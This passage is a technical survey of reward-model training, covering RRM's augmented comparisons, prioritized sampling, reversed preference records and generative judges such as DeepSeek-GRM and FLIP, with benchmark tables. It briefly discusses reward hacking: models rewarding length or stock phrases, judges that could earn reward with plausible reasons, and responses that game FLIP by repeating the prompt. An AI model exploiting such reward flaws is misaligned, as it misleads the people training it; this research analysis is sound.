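Writing and filtering reversed pairs takes a lot of work, and only about a quarter of the 42,000 prompts became RPR items. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), short for "robust reward model", creates new comparisons from responses already in a dataset.

#### The causal argument

Liu and colleagues assume that two signals may affect an annotator's label. The contextual signal, S, measures how much better one response meets the prompt's needs than the other. The artifact, A, covers anything that depends only on the responses, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. They want a reward model in which S affects the label and A doesn't.

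Ordinary data can't always separate the two. Suppose the label follows

P(y1 ≻ y2 | x) = σ(b_S S + b_A A),

and that the response that suits the prompt better is also longer in every record, by an amount that makes A equal to S. A model with weights b_S = 1 and b_A = 0 then predicts exactly the same labels as one with b_S = 0 and b_A = 1. Even an imperfect correlation is tempting. If the longer response wins 80% of the time, a model can be 80% accurate just by counting words.

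A reward model needs training examples in which the features typical of winning responses conflict with relevance to the prompt, so that it can learn to separate the two. For example, a long chili recipe may have all of those features but be useless to someone who asks why the sky is blue.

#### The labels

The method shuffles the dataset twice, so that each record gains two random partners. The three records contain six responses, and RRM compares them under the original record's prompt:

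| Responses compared under x | Label | New records |
|---|---|---|
| Both correspond to x | The original label | None |
| Only one corresponds to x | The corresponding response wins | 8 |
| Neither corresponds to x | Tie | 6 |

In one record, x1 is a request for one sentence about the sky, y_w is the one-sentence answer, and y_l is the detailed answer. One partner for this record is the question about Turkey's capital, with "Ankara" and "Istanbul" as its responses. Under x1, both answers about the sky beat both "Ankara" and "Istanbul", which tie with each other. A tie has a target probability of 0.5, so the loss is lowest when the reward gap is zero.

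A prompt-blind reward model can learn nothing from the eight win-or-lose records. Each response wins four comparisons under its own prompt and loses four under other prompts, because each of the two shuffles sends it to one other record, where it loses to both of that record's own responses. A model that gives each response a single score, whatever the prompt, does best by scoring all responses equally, for an average loss of log 2. A model that checks whether the response fits the prompt can bring the loss close to zero.

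But the labels mostly test whether a response is on topic. A random partner will almost never be another question about the sky, so the added records don't teach the model that the detailed answer should win under x2, where the user asks for detail. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) makes the contrast finer by giving a strong language model a slightly off-topic version of the prompt and using its response as the bad one in reward-model training. The paper warns that the pairs would otherwise be too easy to tell apart.

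The ties are more questionable than the wins, because they train the model to ignore differences in quality, such as clarity, that should count under any prompt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a more serious problem with ties between a safe response and an unsafe one, which should not be treated as equal just because neither fits the prompt. The rules can also let an unsafe response win if annotators rejected it under its own prompt and it is now compared with an off-topic response. Liu and colleagues suggest filtering such records with a safety model or written rules.

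They also claim to prove that training on the added records removes the artifact's influence. This claim is too strong because the original records remain in the mixture, and the longer response wins in about 60% of them. The added records therefore only weaken the correlation between length and preference.

#### Results

The original dataset had 700,000 records, so the method could add 9.8 million. Liu and colleagues first trained a standard model, ran it on a random half of the new records, and kept those where its predicted probability differed from the target by at least 0.2. They kept about 1.7 million of the 4.9 million, which brought the total to 2.4 million including the original records. Because the filter selects the standard model's mistakes, the kept records tend to counter its biases, and the chosen responses in the final mixture are shorter on average than the rejected ones.

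Both models started from Gemma-2-9b-it. They differ from the usual design in that they read the prompt and both responses together and output the probability that one is better. Their accuracies on RewardBench, in percent, were:

| | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.8 | 51.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 80.6 |
| RRM | 96.5 | 65.6 | 83.9 | 90.6 | 84.2 |

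The gain was largest on Chat Hard, where the worse response often looks attractive. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning score fell because artifacts matter less in mathematics and code. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the average score rose by only 1.2 points.

Each reward model then selected training data for a DPO policy. AlpacaEval 2 compares a policy's answers with GPT-4's and estimates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long. MT-Bench scores answers in two-turn conversations out of 10. ODIN is an earlier method that separates the reward for length from the reward for quality.

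| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33.5% | 41.1% | 7.27 | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 8.39 | 1,559 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 8.31 | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 51.7% | 43.2% | 8.44 | 1,722 |

Most of this improvement seems to come from correcting the preference for longer responses. RRM raised the length-controlled win rate by 19 points but the raw win rate by only 2, and ODIN, which corrects only for length, achieved about three quarters of the length-controlled gain. The result is somewhat stronger with best-of-64 selection, where the raw win rate rose from 57.6% to 63.0%. Leaving out the ties made almost no difference, so developers worried about safety could probably drop them.

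RRM also works on artifacts other than length. In one test, Liu and colleagues added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses in the training data. They then added the same words to a random share of new responses and had each reward model pick the best of 8 or 64. The standard model picked responses with the phrase more often than RRM did. A similar test with bold type and an emoji had the same outcome. These experiments show that RRM weakens prompt-free preferences, which makes reversals easier because Δ_rel has less to overcome, but they don't measure whether the model gets reversals right.

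### Prioritized sampling

The method of Mao and colleagues trains first on the records where Δ_free is small. It estimates Δ_free for each record during training by scoring the record's two responses under other prompts, and it adds no records to the data.

#### Why a small prompt-free gap matters

Suppose a reward model scores the chosen response 3 points above the rejected one in two records. In the first, Δ_free is −1 and Δ_rel is 4, so the prompt-dependent part of the score outweighs a general preference for the rejected response. In the second, Δ_free is 4 and Δ_rel is −1, so the model ranks the responses correctly even though the prompt-dependent part wrongly favors the rejected response. The standard loss is 0.049 for both, so ordinary training doesn't distinguish between them.

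Mao and colleagues argue that a record with a small or negative Δ_free is useful whether the update raises Δ_rel or Δ_free. A higher Δ_rel means the model makes better use of the prompt, and a higher Δ_free means it is less biased against the chosen response. A record with a large positive Δ_free is less useful. If Δ_rel is also large, the loss is already close to zero. If Δ_rel is small, another update would probably strengthen the bias that produced the large Δ_free.

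#### The procedure

Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a record at random and use the current model to compute Δ_free between the chosen and rejected responses.
2. If Δ_free is below a threshold λ, add the record to the batch. Otherwise, return it to the dataset.
3. Repeat until the batch is full, then update the model with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.
4. Divide all the values of Δ_free from this step, including those of the returned records, into a low and a high cluster, and find the boundary b between them.
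5. Replace λ with αλ + (1 − α)b, where α is 0.8 or 0.9.

The threshold λ starts at 0. Suppose a batch needs two records, α is 0.9, and the procedure draws records with Δ_free of 3, 2, −1, 0.3 and −0.5. The records at −1 and −0.5 go into the batch, and the others return to the dataset. The low cluster contains −1, −0.5 and 0.3, with a mean of −0.4, and the high cluster contains 2 and 3, with a mean of 2.5. The boundary halfway between these means is 1.05, so λ moves from 0 to 0.105. If the boundary stayed there, λ would pass 0.3 after four steps, and the record at 0.3 could then enter a batch.

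The threshold has to move because the scale of the rewards changes as the model learns. Averaging over steps keeps one unusual batch from shifting it too far. A returned record may qualify later, once the model has changed. Each record can return only a limited number of times, so the procedure doesn't cycle endlessly through records with large gaps. RewardBench averages varied only between 0.70 and 0.72 across two clustering methods and two values of α.

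For public datasets, Mao and colleagues approximate the prompt weights by giving the record's own prompt a fixed weight p and dividing the rest equally among randomly chosen prompts. This makes the estimate rough. In the running example, the gap is 3 under x1, and a good model's gap should be 1 under an unrelated prompt. With p = 0.5, the estimated Δ_free is 2, twice the correct value, and a higher p increases the error.

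Mao and colleagues say they want the absolute value of Δ_free to be small, but their procedure prioritizes negative values of any size. This creates another risk, because a large negative value can result from an annotator mistakenly labeling a plainly worse response as the winner. The method would repeatedly sample such errors, and the experiments don't measure how much harm this does.

*DynaCF* (2026) also uses the model's behavior during training, but it changes the weight of each record instead of postponing the record. It uses simple rules to edit a response's surface features while preserving its content, then sets the weights based on how sensitive the model is to these edits. Records without a valid edit keep their original weight.

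#### Results on length-biased and ordinary data

In a controlled test, Mao and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on their length-biased dataset, drawn from SHP, a public collection of preferences between Reddit comments. Prioritized sampling raised the RewardBench average from 50.6% under standard training to 55.8%, with a standard deviation of about 1 point over three runs. The largest gains were in chat and safety, at 9 points each. The improvement is clear, but the model was weak, scoring close to chance after standard training.

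The improvement occurred because records in which the shorter response won had a falling Δ_free, so they entered the batches more often and offset the imbalance. Balancing the lengths in advance might have worked as well, but the experiment did not include that comparison. With prioritized sampling, however, developers don't need to know which artifact to balance.

The main experiments used larger models and ordinary data, with Mao and colleagues' own run of RRM for comparison. These are the RewardBench averages over three runs:

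| Model and training data | Standard | RRM | Prioritized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 300,000 mixed records | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B, the same records | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3-8B, SHP | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B, SHP | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The order is the same in every row, and the standard deviations are mostly 0.01 to 0.03. Mao and colleagues attribute their method's advantage over RRM to RRM's artificial records, which they say interfere with real preferences. They train only on people's original labels and use non-corresponding pairs only to measure the model. Their explanation is reasonable but untested. RRM raised the reasoning score from 0.78 to 0.82 in their run but lowered it by 4 points in Liu and colleagues' experiment, so the artificial records don't consistently do damage.

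The reward models trained on SHP also served to improve Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first three rows give length-controlled and raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent:

| Test | Standard | RRM | Prioritized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 33.2 / 42.5 | 35.3 / 38.4 | 38.5 / 45.0 |
| Best of 32 | 35.8 / 45.1 | 41.1 / 44.9 | 44.7 / 48.3 |
| DPO | 30.5 / 38.8 | 39.5 / 40.9 | 40.6 / 42.3 |
| DPO, MT-Bench, first and second turns | 7.83 / 6.51 | 8.35 / 7.46 | 8.44 / 8.03 |

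Prioritized sampling raised the raw win rate by about 3 points in each AlpacaEval test, so shorter answers don't fully explain the gain. With DPO, it led RRM by only about 1 point on either measure, which is within the variation between runs.

None of these tests requires a reward model to reverse a preference, and *RMGAP* criticizes RewardBench and similar benchmarks for assuming a universal preference. The average of 0.82 is evidence that prioritized sampling produces a better general judge, but it is unknown whether it also makes the model change its ranking when the prompt requires it.

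### When reversed records help and when they hurt

Mao and colleagues trained on reversals in one experiment, and the result seems to contradict the success of the RPR data. For a random half of SHP, they copied each record, added a sentence to the copy's prompt and swapped its labels. If the originally chosen response was the longer one, the added sentence was "Give a response that is as short as possible." Otherwise, it asked for the longest possible response.

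These are the RewardBench results for the 1-billion-parameter model, in percent:

| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original records only | 84.9 | 31.3 | 42.8 | 49.0 | 52.0 |
| Standard, with reversed records | 80.7 | 28.5 | 40.2 | 36.5 | 46.4 |
| Prioritized, with reversed records | 84.3 | 30.9 | 43.2 | 46.7 | 51.6 |

With standard training, the reversed records lowered the model's accuracy by 5.6 points, to below chance. Mao and colleagues found that the model's prompt-free preference had come to favor the responses that people originally rejected. They attribute this to the new labels, which the model could learn from length more easily than the original preferences. Prioritized sampling recovered almost all the loss by concentrating on the original records.

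The RPR data differ from these records in ways that could explain the opposite result:

| | Reversed SHP records | RPR records |
|---|---|---|
| What reverses the preference | One of two fixed sentences | Thousands of criteria and scenarios |
| What predicts the new winner | Length alone, given the sentence | Whatever the context calls for |
| Quality of the new winner | People had rejected it | GPT-4 Turbo had judged it good |
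| Starting model | A general language model, 1B | An existing reward model, 7B |
| RewardBench, before and after | 52.0, 46.4 | 81.8, 83.8 |

The quality of the newly preferred response may matter as much as the variety of the contexts. Training on a reversed SHP record pushes the model to favor a response that people liked less, so if the model makes little use of the added sentence, the reversed record cancels what the model learned about quality from the original.

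For example, suppose the hidden state has one entry for quality and one for fit to the length instruction. In the original record, the chosen response's hidden state exceeds the rejected one's by (2, 0), since there is no instruction to fit. In the reversed record, the difference is (−2, 2), because the new winner is worse but fits the instruction. If all weights start at zero and the learning rate is 0.1, one training step on both records together changes the weights by 0.05 × (2, 0) + 0.05 × (−2, 2) = (0, 0.1), so the model learns about length but not quality. With longer training it could learn both, because the reversed record has less influence as the length weight begins to predict its preference. In an RPR record, both responses are good, so the difference is closer to (0, 2) and the weight for quality barely changes.

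A high proportion of context-dependent records can't be harmful in itself. RPR data made up 60% of Pitis and colleagues' mixture, and the other 40% was ordinary UltraFeedback data, which still rewarded general quality.

More recent evidence supports reversed records whose new winner is a good response. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from answers that break an instruction but are otherwise sound, such as three bullet points where the user asked for two. The language model corrects its own answer with a hint from a stronger model, which gives an ordinary record in which the correction wins. The stronger model then writes a new prompt that the original answer satisfies, which gives a reversed record in which the original answer wins. The new prompt must replace the instruction that the answer broke, not just delete it. Answers with factual errors,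 unsafe content or missing parts never become winners.

This produced 1,443 ordinary records and 282 reversed ones, which Wang and colleagues used to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO. On held-out pairs, accuracy under the new prompts rose from 6.8% to 62.3%, while accuracy under the original prompts held steady. A model that ignored the prompt and ranked every pair correctly under the original prompt would score 0% under the new one, so 6.8% means the model still rejected the originally rejected response in almost every pair. The improved score of 62.3% is much higher but not far above chance. Because the same stronger model wrote the training and test prompts, Wang and colleagues repeated the test with prompts from another model and found a similar improvement.

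Adding the reversed records did not reduce general performance here. Over three runs, the average on IFEval, a test of following instructions, was 88.8% with them and 87.8% without. On a multilingual test with three turns of conversation, training on ordinary records alone lowered the average from 77.8% to 76.4%, and adding the reversed records raised it to 79.2%. Wang and colleagues attribute these results to how closely the new prompts match what each answer achieves. But they trained a policy, and DPO's implicit rewards can generalize differently from an explicit reward model's.

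The two results on reward models are therefore compatible, though nobody has isolated the cause of the difference. The SHP and RPR experiments differ in their contexts, responses, starting models and amount of ordinary data. RewardBench also doesn't test whether the model that fell to 46.4% had learned to follow the length instructions. A test on new prompts that ask for short or long answers would settle that, and training the same model on RPR data would show how much of the loss came from the SHP reversals.

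## Judges that work out their criteria from the prompt

A standard reward model outputs a number as soon as it has read the prompt and response. A generative reward model first writes text, such as a list of criteria or a comparison of two answers, and bases its verdict on that text. If the prompt is "Why is the sky blue? Answer in one sentence", the model can write that a good answer is one sentence long. Everything it writes afterwards can draw on that statement, so the instruction can affect the score more directly.

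Training doesn't force the model to base its judgment on criteria drawn from the prompt. The next two designs use reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for preferring the response labeled as better and −1 otherwise. This reward doesn't depend on the judge's written reasons. A judge that always favored the better-written response and gave plausible reasons would get the full reward wherever that response had won. As with the ordinary training loss, a model can therefore do well on the training data while making little use of the prompt.

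### Criteria for a query and its responses

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepSeek-GRM, which reads the prompt together with all the candidate responses. It then writes weighted criteria, assesses each response against them, and gives it a score from 1 to 10.

In one example, a user asked for an expansive review for a behavioral neuroscience exam, with explanations by analogy or metaphor. DeepSeek-GRM generated four criteria: depth of the analogies (30%), coverage of the core information (30%), clarity (20%) and engagement (20%). It rated the second response's analogies as more creative and scored the responses 8 and 9, which matched the label. A single-score model trained from the same base model on the same preference data scored them 0.47 and 0.32, ranking the wrong one higher.

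The two most heavily weighted criteria come from the request, but clarity and engagement would suit almost any prompt. A general preference for lively writing could have produced the same verdict, so the example doesn't show that the verdict depended on the request.

### Reasoning before a choice

The judges in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) read a prompt and exactly two responses, reason at length, and choose the better one. Their instructions list the same criteria for every prompt: instruction fidelity, helpfulness, accuracy, harmlessness and level of detail. The judges have to work out what these criteria mean for each prompt as they reason.

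Suppose the judge compares the one-sentence answer about the sky with the detailed one. Under x1, which asks for one sentence, it might reason that both are accurate but that the detailed answer's four paragraphs break the instruction, and choose the one-sentence answer. Under x2, which asks for detail, it might reason that the one-sentence answer leaves out the physics, and choose the detailed one. The judge outputs only a choice, so scoring an answer requires more comparisons. With four candidate answers, each is compared with the other three, and the Elo system used in chess converts the wins and losses into ratings.

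The paper also reports results for judges trained on the same data to choose without reasoning, which isolates the effect of the written reasoning. On RewardBench, reasoning raised the 32-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 90.9% to 98.3% in the reasoning category (mathematics and code), but lowered it from 85.1% to 81.1% on the deceptive pairs of Chat Hard. The 7-billion-parameter judge gained 10.5 points in the reasoning category and less than 2 in either chat category. Writing out reasoning evidently helps a judge check whether an answer is correct, but these results give little sign that it helps a judge recognize what a user wants from a chat response.

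### Rubrics fixed before any response

A judge that sees the responses first could choose criteria to fit the one it already favors. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) prevent this by writing the criteria from the prompt alone in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. GPT-5 writes a weighted rubric for each prompt, and a smaller model turns explicit constraints, such as length limits, into short programs that check them. The same rubric and programs apply to every response to that prompt.

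Three scores make up the reward:

- The rubric score, s_r, is the weighted average over the criteria. A language model marks each one yes (1), partly (0.5) or no (0).
- The code score, s_c, is the share of programs that the response passes.
- The global score, s_g, is a language model's overall mark out of 10, divided by 10. It doesn't use the rubric.

In the tests of ranking accuracy, the reward is the plain average of the three, or of s_r and s_g if the prompt has no checkable constraint.

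For x1, an invented rubric might require the correct cause (weight 3) and nothing beyond the question (weight 1), with a program that checks for exactly one sentence. For x2, it might require the correct cause (3), why scattering depends on wavelength (3), and why the sky isn't violet (2), with no program. The scores could then be:

| Prompt and answer | Rubric | Code | Global | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
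| x1, one-sentence answer | 1.00 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.90 |
| x1, detailed answer | 0.75 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| x2, one-sentence answer | 0.38 | none | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| x2, detailed answer | 0.88 | none | 0.9 | 0.89 |

The preference reverses as it should, and the rubric and code scores show why.

### Inferring the prompt from the response

FLIP, a method from Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, scores a response without asking a model to judge it. A language model sees only the response and writes the single instruction that most plausibly produced it. The reward is the overlap between this inferred instruction and the real prompt. The method needs no preference data, and the paper tests it mainly on models with up to 8 billion parameters, which tend to be poor judges.

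The overlap measure is the word-level F1 score, after removing punctuation, capitals and articles. Precision is the share of the inferred words that occur in the real prompt, recall is the share of the real prompt's words that occur in the inferred one, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the inferred prompt + words in the real prompt).

One real prompt asks for reasons for and against the use of the atomic bomb in 1945, which leaves 10 words. From the chosen response, the model inferred a 29-word request for a balanced analysis, with 8 matching words, which gives a score of (2 × 8)/(10 + 29) = 0.41. From the rejected response, which discusses public opinion before and after the bombings, it inferred a 32-word request with 7 matching words, which gives (2 × 7)/(10 + 32) = 0.33. The paper reports 0.341 and 0.318, which don't quite follow from its formula but rank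 the responses in the same order.

The measure can also reverse a preference when the prompt changes. Suppose the model infers "Explain in one sentence why the sky is blue" from the one-sentence answer and "Explain in detail the physics of why the sky is blue" from the detailed one. The one-sentence answer scores higher under x1 (0.88 to 0.59), but the detailed answer scores higher under x2 (0.94 to 0.75).

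#### What a response-only preference can still do

A FLIP score depends partly on the prompt, because it compares the real prompt with the inferred instruction. But the inferred instruction depends only on the response, and some responses lead to instructions that overlap more with almost any prompt. If a response's style leads the model to add "in a neutral tone" to the inferred instruction, the extra words usually lower precision whatever the user asked. Long responses also give the model more text to infer from. FLIP's advantage over ordinary judging was largest when all the candidates were long, although the paper reports no growth in response length when a policy was trained with FLIP.

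A response can also reveal its prompt by repeating it. When Wang and colleagues inserted a paraphrase of the prompt into rejected responses, FLIP's accuracy fell but stayed above that of other judging methods under comparable attacks. Training a policy with FLIP didn't make it repeat prompts more often. The share of responses that repeated the whole prompt word for word fell from 5.3% to 2.3%, and the share that paraphrased it stayed at about 35%.

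The larger problem is that the score misses much of what makes a response good. A correct and an incorrect explanation of the sky can lead the model to infer the same prompt, and so receive the same score. Averaged over 13 small models, FLIP chose the best of four responses 59.6% of the time on RewardBench 2's Focus category, which tests whether responses stay on topic. Its accuracy was 27.9% on factual accuracy, 27.2% on mathematics and 23.3% on precise instructions, where random choice gives 25%. Given the last figure, small models probably seldom recover a constraint such as "in one sentence", so the example about the sky is optimistic. Refusals are also a problem, as they are for Lu and colleagues' decoder, so the paper leaves safety prompts out of its tests.

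### Accuracy against single-score models

The table compares each method with a model that outputs a single score. The last column shows results for the category that depends most on the prompt's instructions or on resisting an attractive but worse answer. The method's percentage comes first in each cell.

| Method | Single-score model | Overall | Closest category to prompt use |
|---|---|---|---|
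| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B, one pass | Same base model and preference data | 69.9 / 68.6 | Instruction following (IFEval): 59.8 / 66.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 samples, filtered | The same | 72.8 / 68.6 | IFEval: 70.4 / 66.0 |
| Reward reasoning, 32B | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 91.2 / 94.3 | Chat Hard: 81.1 / 89.9 |
| Rubric, code and global score, Qwen3.5-35B | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 85.1 / 84.1 | Precise instructions: 71.0 / 66.2 |
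| FLIP, Qwen3-0.6B | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 36.3 / 62.3 | Precise instructions: 24.6 / 40.0 |

The overall figures come from different benchmarks, so only figures in the same row can be meaningfully compared. FLIP's row is approximate because the benchmark's leaderboard treats unreadable verdicts more leniently than the paper does.

DeepSeek-GRM's single-pass lead over the single-score model is doubtful. The single-score model's four category scores on RewardBench average 87.1, but the paper gives its total as 81.7, and another model in the same table has the opposite mismatch. If the two totals were swapped, the single-score model's overall average is 70.0 and the lead disappears. DeepSeek-GRM's clearest advantage is on harmlessness. On RMB, another benchmark, it identified the best of several responses 57.0% of the time on harmlessness, against 33.6% for the single-score model.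 On helpfulness it was slightly behind, at 62.3% against 64.0%.

Reward reasoning does far better when answers are definitely right or wrong. When judges chose among 32 answers to knowledge and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter model was correct 77.4% of the time and the Skywork model 55.8%. This doesn't prove that the judge uses the question, even though choosing a correct answer should require it. The mathematical reward models discussed earlier kept most of their benefit from selection after the question was removed.

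The result for precise instructions is better evidence that rubrics help. In this category, the same language model scored 61.8% when it judged without rubrics and 71.0% with the full method. A judge can't easily tell whether a response follows an exact instruction without reading the instruction. Part of the gain may come from GPT-5, which wrote the rubrics but did not judge the responses. The method's narrow overall lead over Skywork also depends on one category, prompts with several acceptable answers. Without that category, the method averages 82.7% and Skywork averages 84.7%.

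None of these benchmarks tests whether a ranking changes correctly with the prompt. *RMGAP* does, and the best general-purpose language model acting as judge was about as accurate on it as the best single-score model. Written criteria would make such a test more informative, because an experimenter could change the prompt and check whether the criteria change, and then whether the scores follow them.

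### Wrong, missing and overridden criteria

Poor criteria don't help a judge much. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge Chat Hard pairs with no criteria, with its own criteria, and with only those of its criteria that had led to the correct verdict. Its accuracy was 76.1%, 75.9% and 77.8% respectively. The last method requires knowing the right answers in advance, so it can't be used in practice. Training appears to make criteria more useful, since DeepSeek-GRM's overall accuracy falls from 69.9% to 67.5% when it doesn't write them.

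Some prompts don't contain enough information for a judge to work out good criteria. For example, a rubric for "Why is the sky blue?" that requires detailed physics is a guess about the user. If the guess is wrong, the judge has made the context-inference error, but a developer can read and correct it because the rubric is written down.

Missing a constraint can reverse the ranking. Suppose the model that extracts constraints misses the words "in one sentence", so the rubric for x1 requires only the correct cause. Both answers then get full marks on the rubric, and the detailed answer wins by 0.95 to 0.85 because its global score is 0.9 rather than 0.7. The global score is meant to capture qualities that separate criteria miss, but it also lets a preference for impressive writing affect the reward.

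Good criteria can still lead to a wrong verdict if the judge misapplies them. In one programming example, DeepSeek-GRM judged two functions three times and gave correctness the most weight each time. Two runs preferred the correct function, but the other found the same fault in both and gave each a score of 8. Summed over the three runs, the scores favored the correct function 27 to 20. A judge may also decide first and write its reasons afterward. When Liu and colleagues gave a model the right answer while generating training examples, its critiques sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks.

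### What the extra computation costs

To choose the best of 32 responses, a single-score model processes each one once and generates no text. FLIP also makes one call per response. Its input is shorter because it leaves out the prompt, but it has to write some reasoning and an instruction. DeepSeek-GRM can score the whole set in one pass, but its best results use 32 passes and a second reward model that discards the less reliable half. Running the passes in parallel limits the delay but not the total computation, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this computation hinders large-scale use in reinforcement learning.

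For 32 responses, pairwise reasoning needs 31 comparisons in a knockout tournament, or 496 if every response is compared with every other. With five votes per comparison, the judge writes 155 or 2,480 passages of reasoning. A knockout is enough for best-of-N selection, but it doesn't produce the full set of ratings the paper uses for reinforcement learning.

Weng and colleagues write each rubric only once and can reuse it throughout training, but the number of judgments still grows with the number of criteria. A rubric with 10 criteria requires 320 judgments for 32 responses, plus 32 global scores. The code checks add almost no computation, so a constraint that a program can verify takes much less compute to enforce than one that a language model has to judge.
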